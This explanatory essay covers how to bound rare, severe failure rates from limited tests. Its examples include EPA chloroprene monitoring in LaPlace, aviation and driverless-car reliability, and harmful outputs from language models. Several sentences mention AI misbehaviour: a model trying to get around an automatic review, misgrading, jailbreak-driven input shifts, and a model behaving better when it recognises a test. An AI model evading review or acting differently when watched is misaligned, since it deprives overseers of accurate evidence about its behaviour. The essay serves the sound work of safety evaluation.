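# When Limited Testing Can Support Conclusions About Rare, Severe Failures

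## Why rare, severe failures are hard to measure

A rare, severe failure happens in a tiny share of a system's operation but does serious harm. For example, a chemical plant might leak toxic vapour on a few days a year, or a language model might refuse nearly every request for a dangerous recipe but answer one. Regulators and developers have to judge how likely and how bad these failures are from tests that cover a small part of what the system will do, and often the failure never occurs in those tests.

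### An air monitor and a language model

The Denka Performance Elastomer plant in LaPlace, Louisiana, made the synthetic rubber neoprene until it suspended production in May 2025, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Fines Denka $1M Over Hazardous Waste Mishandling at Louisiana Facility*. Neoprene is made from chloroprene, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified as a likely human carcinogen in 2010. In May 2016, the agency began sampling the air at six sites around the plant, including two schools and a hospital. It collected 24-hour samples every third day at first and every sixth day from March 2019, according to its web page *LaPlace, Louisiana*. New emission controls lowered the average chloroprene levels, but short spikes continued. EPA (2024) acknowledged in a background sheet that periodic 24-hour samples limited its ability to pinpoint when the spikes occurred,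 how often they occurred and how large they were.

Infrequent sampling can miss a rare, extreme reading. EPA's *Air Monitoring for Chloroprene Concentrations in LaPlace, LA* (2020) reports 98.7 micrograms of chloroprene per cubic metre (µg/m³) at the levee monitor on 13 October 2018, compared with 2.22 three days earlier and 0.144 three days later. The agency was sampling every third day at the time and later moved to every sixth day. On the later schedule, it would have had an even chance of missing the 13 October reading and recording only the 2.22 and 0.144 on either side. That one sample accounts for roughly a quarter of the levee's average from March 2018 to July 2020 (98.7 spread over about 200 samples is 0.5, and the average was 1.8).

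Language models present the same problem, with a much larger gap between testing and use. A developer might test a model on a thousand queries, find no dangerous answers and release it. Anthropic's *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares thousands of test examples with possibly billions of queries a day in use, and warns that a model can therefore look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information after release.

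Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a small sample can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests, without "jailbreaks" (wording contrived to get around safety training). Each model first answered every request once, always choosing the most likely next word. They then drew 10,000 answers per request with ordinary random sampling. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on the single try, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them over the 10,000 tries. The corresponding figures were 1.6% and 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.3% and 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

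### What the terms mean

The failure rate is the probability that one use, query, hour or mile of operation produces the failure in question. It depends on how that failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports three failure rates for the same model on the same data, using three nested definitions: harmful answers only; harmful answers plus any failure to refuse; and both of these plus gibberish.

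A failure rate is also specific to the system's operating conditions, meaning the inputs and circumstances that arise in real use and how often each arises. For the plant, these include the wind, the production schedule and the state of the equipment. For a language model, they are the queries people send. Tests are a representative sample if they are drawn from these conditions at the same frequencies.

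Most of the LaPlace samples from 2016 to 2020 are near the bottom of the scale, but four of the regular samples exceed 100 µg/m³. Those four are in the tail of the distribution, which contains the rare, largest values. An average over the whole record gives little information about the tail, even when the tail contributed much of that average, as it did at the levee.

### How often, how severe, and where or when

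Evaluators may have to use limited evidence to determine how often a failure occurs, how severe it is, and where or when it is worst. Good evidence on one of these questions can be useless, or even misleading, for the others.

Two of the LaPlace monitors show this. Before the new controls were in full operation in March 2018, the monitor on Chad Baker Street had the highest average of the six, 8.4 µg/m³, while the one at Acorn Street and Highway 44 averaged 3.5. In that period, 32 regular samples at Chad Baker Street exceeded 20 µg/m³, compared with 6 at Acorn Street. Judging by how often the air was bad, anyone would have picked Chad Baker Street as the problem. But its highest reading was 70, and Acorn Street had the highest of the entire programme, 153, on 21 November 2016. That day the levee monitor read 147 and the one at the high school read 0.388. An agency with its only monitor at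 the school would have recorded a low value and had no reason to look further.

Even the figure of 153 leaves severity uncertain, because it is a daily average. A daily average of 10 µg/m³ could come from a steady 10 or from one hour at 240 and 23 hours of clean air. The difference may matter little for long-term cancer risk, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to trace a release to a particular valve or shift.

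Work on language models divides in a similar way. Angell and colleagues used a second model to score each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted an answer as harmful if it scored 0.75 or above. This count gives the frequency of harmful answers but does not distinguish a vague hint from a set of instructions that would work. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) distinguish "rare event estimation", which deals with the statistics of the events, from "rare event exploration", which deals with their structure and properties.

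The answers can also differ because a system may have several failure modes, or distinct ways of failing. The 2018 controls reduced emissions from the LaPlace plant's stacks. According to Chemical Processing, federal settlement papers allege that chloroprene fumes also escaped from waste that workers moved and dumped in the open air for at least seven years. Denka did not admit the violations. Each mode has its own frequency, severity and location, and a test programme that covers one thoroughly may not cover another at all. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* explains that forecasts about AI systems can be too low when the test set lacks a rare failure mode that is present in deployment.

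### How scale turns rarity into near certainty

Suppose that each use of a system fails with probability p, and that the uses do not affect one another. One use passes without failure with probability 1 − p. All of N uses pass with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure in N uses is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

For a failure rate of one in a million the formula gives the following.

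| Uses (N) | Expected number of failures (N × p) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% |

The top row shows a developer who runs a thousand test queries and has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures. The bottom row shows the same model, with the same failure rate, when the public sends it a billion queries. Running a thousand queries without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate, known as the zero-failure bound, but that limit is far above one in a million.

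The middle and right-hand columns are easy to confuse. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day with a harmful-answer rate of one in a million, and treat the chance of a harmful answer as approximately N × p, which is 1. But N × p is the average number of harmful answers per day. The chance that a given day has at least one is 63%, because some days have two or three and others have none. The two figures nearly agree while N × p is small, as in the first two rows, and diverge as it grows.

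For planning, the expected number of failures is often more useful than the probability of at least one, since it keeps growing after the probability has levelled off near 100%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* multiplies query volume by the failure probability estimated from tests to forecast the number of failures in deployment. It notes that models with similar benchmark scores may differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures.

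If a model fails once in a million queries on average, a developer needs a million queries to expect a single failure, and about a hundred million, enough to expect a hundred failures, to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. A person or program must also grade every answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, call this direct sampling "highly inefficient", and much of the technical work on rare failures consists of attempts to avoid it.

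### What any step from sample to system assumes

When the data contain too few failures to count, an analyst has to go beyond the data. Extrapolation uses a fitted or assumed relation to make a claim outside the range of the data. Anthropic compares it to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold the water is further down. A worst-case projection deliberately assumes unfavourable conditions instead of typical ones. At LaPlace, an engineer could take the plant's highest hourly emission and assume that the wind carries it towards a school all day. This would estimate the concentration at the school, but not how often such a day occurs.

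Claims about a failure rate in use, whether they come from a simple count or from an elaborate extrapolation, rest on four assumptions.

To estimate how often a system fails in use, the test sample has to contain the same kinds of input as the operating conditions, in about the same proportions, or the analyst has to know the difference and correct for it. Developers often break this condition on purpose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that the usual tests before a release consist largely of prompts that developers chose because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. The share of bad answers to such prompts is not an estimate of the share among ordinary queries. Tests can also underestimate failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that a shift in inputs after release, through jailbreaks for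 example, can make catastrophic failures much more common than they were in testing. In air monitoring, the days with a sample may differ from the days without one, a risk that the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) documents.

A test without a recorded failure counts as a success only if the instrument, judge or inspector would have detected a failure had one occurred. In March 2020 the EPA added monitors at LaPlace that took an air sample only when the total of volatile organic compounds passed a set threshold. EPA's *Continuous Air Monitoring for Chloroprene Concentrations in LaPlace, LA* (2020) lists 55 such samples through August, the highest at 4.684 µg/m³. But on 11 April a scheduled sample at Fifth Ward Elementary School, which also had one of the new monitors, measured 16.6 µg/m³, higher than any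 of the triggered samples. The scheduled samples missed emissions too. EPA's *Continuous Air Monitoring Summary Results for Chloroprene* (2020) shows that the 4.684 reading came from Ochsner Hospital on 12 April, while the scheduled samples there on 11 and 17 April detected no chloroprene. In September 2020 the agency replaced the fixed threshold with one that changed over time, which could trigger samples that the fixed one might have missed. With language models, the judge can miss real failures and can also flag harmless answers. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then collecting 10,000 answers per request will make many records that contain only harmless answers look like rare failures.

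The formula for the chance of at least one failure multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the trials are close to independent, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the next. On 13 October 2018, five of the six LaPlace monitors read above 34 µg/m³, and three days later all six read below 0.6. The six readings from each day are closer to one observation of one event than to six separate trials. If a developer produces a thousand test queries by rewording ten originals, those queries have the same weakness. Dependence doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it can make them cluster. If failures at a rate of one in a million always come in batches of a hundred, a million uses still produce one failure on average, but the chance of seeing any falls from 63% to about 1%. A tester is then more likely to see no failures, though any that occur in use will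 come a hundred at a time.

Test results apply to a system only if nothing relevant has changed since the test. After the last of the LaPlace controls became fully operational in March 2018, average concentrations at the six monitors fell by 68% to 78%, according to EPA. Pooling all the samples from 2016 to 2020 would give a figure that is wrong for the plant both before and after the controls. Retraining, new standing instructions or access to a new tool can similarly change how a language model behaves, so a developer who wants to keep using the old results has to show that the change did not affect the failure rate.

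## What a run of tests without a failure shows

How low the zero-failure bound goes depends mostly on how many tests the system has passed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs n independent tests on a representative sample of inputs and sees no failure. If each test fails with probability p, a clean run has probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have been only a 5% event:

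(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

When n tests produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer who runs a thousand queries without a dangerous answer can therefore put the failure rate below about 0.3%. At 0.3%, a million queries would still produce about 3,000 dangerous answers.

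The 95% confidence level is a convention. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 50% it becomes 0.69. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on autonomous vehicles, mentions that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components.

| Clean tests (n) | Bound at 50% confidence | Bound at 95% | Bound at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.23% | 1% | 1.5% |
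| 3,000 | 0.023% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.23 in a million | 1 in a million | 1.5 in a million |

Confidence in this sense describes how demanding the test was. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below the bound, a claim that also requires a view of which rates were plausible before the test.

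Reports on AI systems often give a count of zero failures without the upper bound on the failure rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) list some examples in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. Schoen and colleagues (2025) saw no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that leaves open a rate of up to 3/2,800, or about 0.11%. In another example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model tried to get around an automatic review in 0.0% of samples. Readers need the number of samples to interpret that percentage, because 300 samples would leave open a rate of up to 1%, and 30,000 would leave open a rate of up to 0.01%.

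It is also hard to compare two models when neither fails in testing. Reichherzer and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, and a version of it fine-tuned to write safer code for comparing secret tokens. Two thousand runs of either version typically produced no failure, so each could have had a failure rate of up to 0.15%, and the runs could not show whether the fine-tuning had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it had.

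### Correlated tests and missed failures

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and that the tester notices every failure. When either assumption is false, the true bound is higher than 3/n.

If a thousand queries are rewordings of ten originals, and all the rewordings of an original pass or fail together, the developer has really run ten tests, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 26%. (The shortcut 3/n would give 30%, but it is accurate only for small p.)

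Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe several causes. A driverless car may meet a sudden change in road conditions and make a series of mistakes. A program's first failure may corrupt its internal state and make the next one more likely. They represent this with a simple chain in which a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. Failures then come in runs that last 1/(1 − λ) executions on average, and for a given overall failure rate, longer runs mean longer gaps between them. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is roughly e^(−np(1 − λ)), and setting this to 0.05 gives

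p ≈ 3/(n(1 − λ))

If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and a thousand tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%, compared with 0.3% if the tests were independent.

A clean run contains no failures from which to estimate λ, so Salako and Zhao treat λ as uncertain and work out how much confidence an assessor can still justify. They find that assuming independence sometimes does no harm, but that in some cases a clean run supports less confidence than a run with some failures. A plausible reason is that isolated failures are evidence against clustering, while a clean run fits both a reliable system and an unreliable one that has not yet had a cluster of failures.

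Missed failures have a simpler effect. If the detector catches only a share s of the failures, each test records a failure with probability p × s. The equation becomes (1 − ps)^n = 0.05, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(ns)

If the check on the 2,800 runs caught only half of the misgrading, the bound would be 0.21%. Road statistics also miss events. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in the United States and an estimated 382 including unreported ones, so about half are reported. For injuries the figures are 77 and 103, so about three-quarters are reported.

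A tester can estimate s by planting known failures among the tests. If the detector catches all 20 planted failures, that is a run of 20 tests without a miss, so by the same calculation the detector could still be missing up to 14% of failures. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than real ones. If a model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested, the failures never occur in the tests, and correcting for s does not help.

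### After the first failure

If one test out of n fails, the natural estimate of the failure rate is 1/n. For the upper bound, the tester now looks for the p at which seeing one failure or none would have been a 5% event:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

For large n, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n with one failure, 6.3/n with two, and 7.8/n with three. A single misgraded run in 2,800 would have raised the bound from 0.11% to 0.17%. The testers would then have needed about 4,400 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 0.11%.

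Developers usually repair the fault and may then want to leave the failure out of the count. Leaving it out assumes the repair worked and did no damage. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure, so in effect much of the count starts again.

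Finding and fixing faults also becomes slower as the software improves. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, over 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, over 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the estimated time less than four times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, which leaves the rare ones for later. Littlewood and Strigini cite earlier work on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time.

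### Failure rates too low to test for

For some systems the required failure rate is so low that no one can test for long enough to confirm it. The best-known requirement, from civil aviation, is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini justify this figure by pointing out that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that the system is only one of many on each aircraft.

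By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by another route. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the software, they show, the probability that it survives a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

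t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have an even chance of running for another 10⁹ hours without failing, it would first have to run for 10⁹ hours without failing.

The aviation figure Littlewood and Strigini quote excluded software faults. The airliner software guidance they cite set no numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters had found no way to estimate them with enough confidence. The guidance relied instead on good development practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini think provide far less assurance than is needed.

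Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, calculated how long a tester would have to wait for a single failure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example requires a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is stricter than the aviation requirement.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
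|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They also examined possible shortcuts. One is to test faster than real time, which works for a system that rarely has to act. If a system receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip. A developer can run many copies of a language model in parallel, so testing time is less of an obstacle than the cost of grading the answers.

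A second shortcut is to fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs. Even if the trend held, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and waiting for the last one to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years.

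A third is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers make similar mistakes on difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Testing also cannot establish that the versions in a very reliable system fail independently. If each version fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and joint failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing will probably contain no joint failure. An engineer who then assumes independence will calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

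Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show the same for them. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years if the cars are as safe as people. By 2020, when Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo alone had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads, and the record of driverless cars in service has since become a source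 of evidence itself.

The 275-million-mile test is also hard for a safe fleet to pass. A fleet as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. A fleet ten times safer would still have about a one in four chance of causing a death and failing.

In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complained that the driverless-car paper mentioned neither of the two 1993 aerospace papers. All three use much the same arithmetic, but the driverless-car paper has a different target. A large fleet can drive just about enough miles to demonstrate a rate of one death in 100 million miles, but a complex program that has not already spent decades in service cannot be run for long enough to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

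### What prior knowledge adds

The rule of three gives the same answer for a thermostat and a flight-control computer if both have passed the same number of tests. It doesn't account for what engineers usually also know, such as how complex the design is, how similar systems have performed and which parts have been checked by other means.

Bayesian inference is a way to include this knowledge. The analyst begins with a prior distribution, which assigns a weight to each possible failure rate p according to how plausible it was before the test. After a run of n tests without a failure, the analyst multiplies each weight by (1 − p)^n, the chance that a system with that failure rate would have passed them all. This removes almost all the weight from high rates and very little from very low ones. The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to one, which gives the posterior distribution.

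The simplest prior is uniform, with every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After n tests without a failure, it gives an expected failure rate of 1/(n + 2), or about 10⁻³ after 1,000 tests. The uniform prior is less neutral than it looks, because it starts from an expected failure rate of one half, which few people would believe of a system they were about to release.

A more optimistic prior gives a lower figure, and when the data contain no failures, the choice of prior can determine the result. In the simplest version of the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, prior belief counts as extra failure-free hours. If an engineer wants an even chance of a million hours without failure and will test for 1,000 hours, the prior has to be equivalent to the other 999,000, so the engineer must believe nearly the whole claim before the test begins.

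Zhao and colleagues describe a related danger. An assessor may have good grounds for a limited statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete distribution, so the assessor normally picks a mathematically convenient one that fits the statement. This choice adds assumptions about the failure rate that nobody has justified, and the system may look safe because of them.

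Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011 according to Salako and Zhao, lets an assessor avoid choosing a full prior distribution. The assessor states only the belief that the evidence supports. Of the many priors compatible with that belief, the method uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion after the test. If the stated belief and the model of the tests are right, the assessor's full prior could not have led to a worse conclusion.

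*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) includes the case of an assessor who has a certain confidence that a catastrophic failure is impossible and no other prior belief. Suppose that this confidence is 90% and that the system then passes 1,000 independent tests. The remaining 10% of belief could be spread over any failure rates above zero. The expected failure rate turns out to be highest when all of it sits at a single rate x, where it is

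0.1 × x(1 − x)^1000 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − x)^1000)

The numerator is the prior probability that the system fails at rate x, multiplied by x and by the chance that such a system passes all the tests. The denominator is the total probability of a clean run, including the 90% chance that the system cannot fail. The worst value of x is about one in 960, because the tests would almost certainly have exposed a much larger rate, and a much smaller one would add little to the expected rate. A system that fails at this rate has a 35% chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

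At the worst value, the clean run raises the assessor's confidence that failure is impossible from 90% to about 96%. Multiplying the remaining 4% or so by one in 960 gives an expected failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is 25 times lower than the 10⁻³ from the uniform prior. The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives the following:

| Prior confidence that failure is impossible | Worst-case expected failure rate after 1,000 clean tests | Expected failures in a million uses |
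|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 280 |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 39 |
| 99% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 |

The right-hand column averages two very different possibilities. In the 90% case, the assessor ends up seeing a 96% chance of no failures at all and a 4% chance of about a thousand, so planning for the average of 39 would be a mistake.

The worst prior also depends on what the assessor wants to claim. Suppose the assessor has 90% prior confidence and wants a limit that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below. The worst prior then puts the remaining 10% just above the limit, because of all the failure rates that contradict the claim, those are the most likely to produce no failures in testing. After 1,000 clean tests, the lowest limit that the assessor can defend is 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 3 × 10⁻³ from the rule of three. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections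 of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that a prior is conservative only relative to the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim.

Few engineers would say that a car cannot possibly cause a death, so Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state some confidence that the failure rate is below a small target. Suppose a company is 90% confident, before any road tests, that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, the company then needs about 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, instead of the 275 million required by the rule of three. With 50% prior confidence it needs 273 million, and with 10% it needs about 476 million. The comparison is rough, because 95% here is the probability that the claim is true, while in the rule of three it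 describes the severity of the test. The method greatly reduces the required mileage only for a company that has strong evidence before it starts to drive.

Salako and Zhao found a worse result when the tests may be correlated. If an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, a growing run of tests without a failure will eventually lower that confidence, because correlation becomes a better explanation for the run than reliability. They call testing futile in this case.

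### Where the 90% comes from

One objection is that the 90% belief needs evidence of its own. Most of the improvement on the uniform prior in the worked case came from that belief, and a developer who wants a lower number can claim to be more confident.

Earlier projects are one source of evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. Success here means that each system actually had the required reliability, which takes long operation to establish. The new system must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects. Even if both conditions are met, a realistic number of projects supports only modest confidence,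 because reaching 99% would take 98 successes in a row.

Expert analysis can also be wrong. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that the intensive and expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents "are so often wrong", and he does not attribute this to wickedness. If one in five such analyses contained a serious error, an assessor could not get 90% confidence from the analysis alone, however small the calculated failure rate.

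The best reply to the objection, made by Zhao and colleagues, is that a driverless car can carry a separate safety system with a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers may be able to build this system without machine learning and verify it by conventional methods. The prior confidence can then rest on that system, even though no one can verify the software that drives the car. To estimate that confidence, they suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and starting with the fraction that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. The assessor lowers that fraction to allow for doubts about the data, and can raise it again after failure-free simulation.

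Verification has limits too. Littlewood and Strigini note that a mathematical proof may contain a mistake, and that even a correct proof applies to a formal description, which may not match the system or its surroundings. In 1993 they thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but had not yet done so for any. For the same reasons, Zhao and colleagues do not treat a successful verification as proof of a zero failure rate. The system may still contain faults that cause failures too rare to have appeared in the historical record.

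The 90% case is a poor fit for language models, because a model that picks each word at random from a weighted list gives almost any text some probability, however small. Confidence that it can never write a dangerous answer would therefore usually be misplaced. Confidence in the controls around the model is easier to justify. If a model can send money only through a payment tool that requires a person's approval, engineers can inspect and test the code that enforces the approval. Those checks could justify confidence that no payment will bypass the approval step, but not that a person will never approve a payment by mistake or that the model will never write a dangerous answer.

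Designers can also require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. About 30,000 representative, failure-free demands would support that figure without any prior belief. A plant that needs a lower probability has to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms.

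## How monitoring networks miss the highest concentrations

A monitoring network can run for years without sampling the worst place or the worst day, because an air monitor stays where someone installed it and a bottle of river water is a sample from one moment. A developer, by contrast, can draw a thousand test queries at random from a log of real ones. The network's chance of missing a hot spot (a place or time at which the hazard is far higher than at nearby places or times) depends mainly on the hot spot's size or duration relative to the gaps between samples.

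### Hot spots between the sampling points

Suppose an inspector takes soil samples at the corners of a square grid, with neighbouring points a distance G apart, to look for a circular patch of contamination with radius r. Sego and Wilson (2007), in *Accounting for False Negatives in Hotspot Detection*, explain the calculation by drawing a circle of radius r around each sampling point. The grid finds the patch whenever the centre of the patch lies inside one of those circles. Each square of the grid contains a quarter of a circle at each corner, which makes one whole circle with area πr², and the square itself has area G². If the centre is equally likely to be anywhere, and r is no more than half of G, the chance of a hit is

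πr²/G²

For larger patches the circles overlap, and the inspector has to subtract the overlap.

| Radius of the patch | Chance that a sample hits it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 G | 3% |
| 0.25 G | 20% |
| 0.5 G | 79% |
| 0.6 G | 95% |
| 0.71 G or more | 100% |

A square sampling grid misses a circular patch of high concentration about four times out of five if the patch's radius is a quarter of the grid spacing. Halving the spacing raises the chance of a hit from 20% to 79% but requires four times as many samples. Guaranteeing a hit requires eight times as many samples as the original grid.

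These figures assume that a sample from contaminated soil always tests positive. Sego and Wilson's method allows for false negatives. If each sample from contaminated soil has a 20% chance of testing negative, the 20% in the table falls to 16% and the 95% falls to 79%.

The method began as a way to locate mineral deposits, and Singer and Wickman published the mathematics in 1969 (Davidson 1994, *ELIPGRID-PC*). Gilbert's 1987 textbook covered its use at contaminated sites, and EPA used his charts to make tables of the probability of missing a hot spot.

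If every sample on the grid is clean, and the samples are reliable, the inspector can rule out a circular patch with a radius above 0.71 G. The result is weak evidence against smaller patches. An inspector who initially put the chance of a patch of radius G/4 at 50% should still put it at 45% after a clean result.

A patch's shape also affects the chance of detecting it. Patches of equal area cover the same number of sampling points on average, so a long, narrow plume that sometimes covers two points is more likely to miss them all than a circle of the same area that can never cover two.

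### Peaks between the sampling days

Sampling every sixth day, as EPA chose to do at LaPlace, has a 5/6 chance of missing a release that lasts one day. If a plant has k such releases, on days unrelated to each other and to the schedule, the chance of missing them all is (5/6)^k. Sampling every third day lowers that chance to (2/3)^k.

| One-day releases (k) | Chance of missing all, sampling every third day | Chance of missing all, sampling every sixth day |
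|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 20% | 48% |
| 8 | 4% | 23% |
| 17 | 0.1% | 4.5% |

On the six-day schedule, the agency would have a 95% chance of sampling at least one release only after 17 separate releases from a plant. It would sample the day with the year's highest concentration only about one year in six, no matter how many releases there were.

The formula fails if the releases follow a pattern that matches the schedule. A sampler that runs every seventh day always runs on the same weekday, so a Wednesday sampler will never record what a factory vents on Saturdays. A six-day schedule covers every day of the week in six weeks, but a polluter who knows the dates can still avoid them.

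A sampler that collects air continuously for two weeks cannot miss a release, but it dilutes it. Suppose a release lasts six hours at 100 times the background concentration. The other 330 of the 336 hours are at background, so the two-week average is

(330 × 1 + 6 × 100)/336 ≈ 2.8

times background. If two-week averages at the site ordinarily vary by a factor of three, the release would not stand out at all.

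The next table compares three ways to sample the same two weeks, for a release that falls within a single day.

| Method | Chance of including the release | Reading if included, relative to background |
|---|---|---|
| One instantaneous sample | 1.8% | 100 |
| One 24-hour sample | 7% | 26 |
| Continuous two-week sample | 100% | 2.8 |

Over many repetitions with randomly chosen sampling times, all three methods give the same average reading. Any of them can measure a long-term mean, although instantaneous samples need far more repetitions to measure it precisely. The continuous sample also puts an upper limit on the peak. Because concentrations cannot be negative, no six-hour period can have averaged more than 56 times the two-week mean (336 hours divided by 6 hours). For this release, the limit is about 155 times background, and the true figure was 100 times background. Intermittent samples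 give no upper limit for the days they skip.

### Pesticide peaks in streams

Rain washes pesticides off fields in pulses that may last only hours, so stream monitoring is a good test of these calculations. In *Daily stream samples reveal highly complex pesticide occurrence and potential toxicity*, Norman, Mahler and colleagues (2020) monitored 14 small streams in the US Midwest and Southeast for 10 to 14 weeks and tested for more than 200 pesticides and their breakdown products. They compared daily composites (water collected over a day and combined), weekly composites, and single samples taken once a week. They predicted possible harm to aquatic invertebrates where concentrations exceeded benchmarks for short-term toxicity.

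The daily composites pointed to possible harm at 11 of the 14 streams, the weekly composites at three, and the single weekly samples at none. An agency with only the single samples would have had no reason to suspect any of the streams. Most of the predicted toxicity came from insecticides that were present only briefly.

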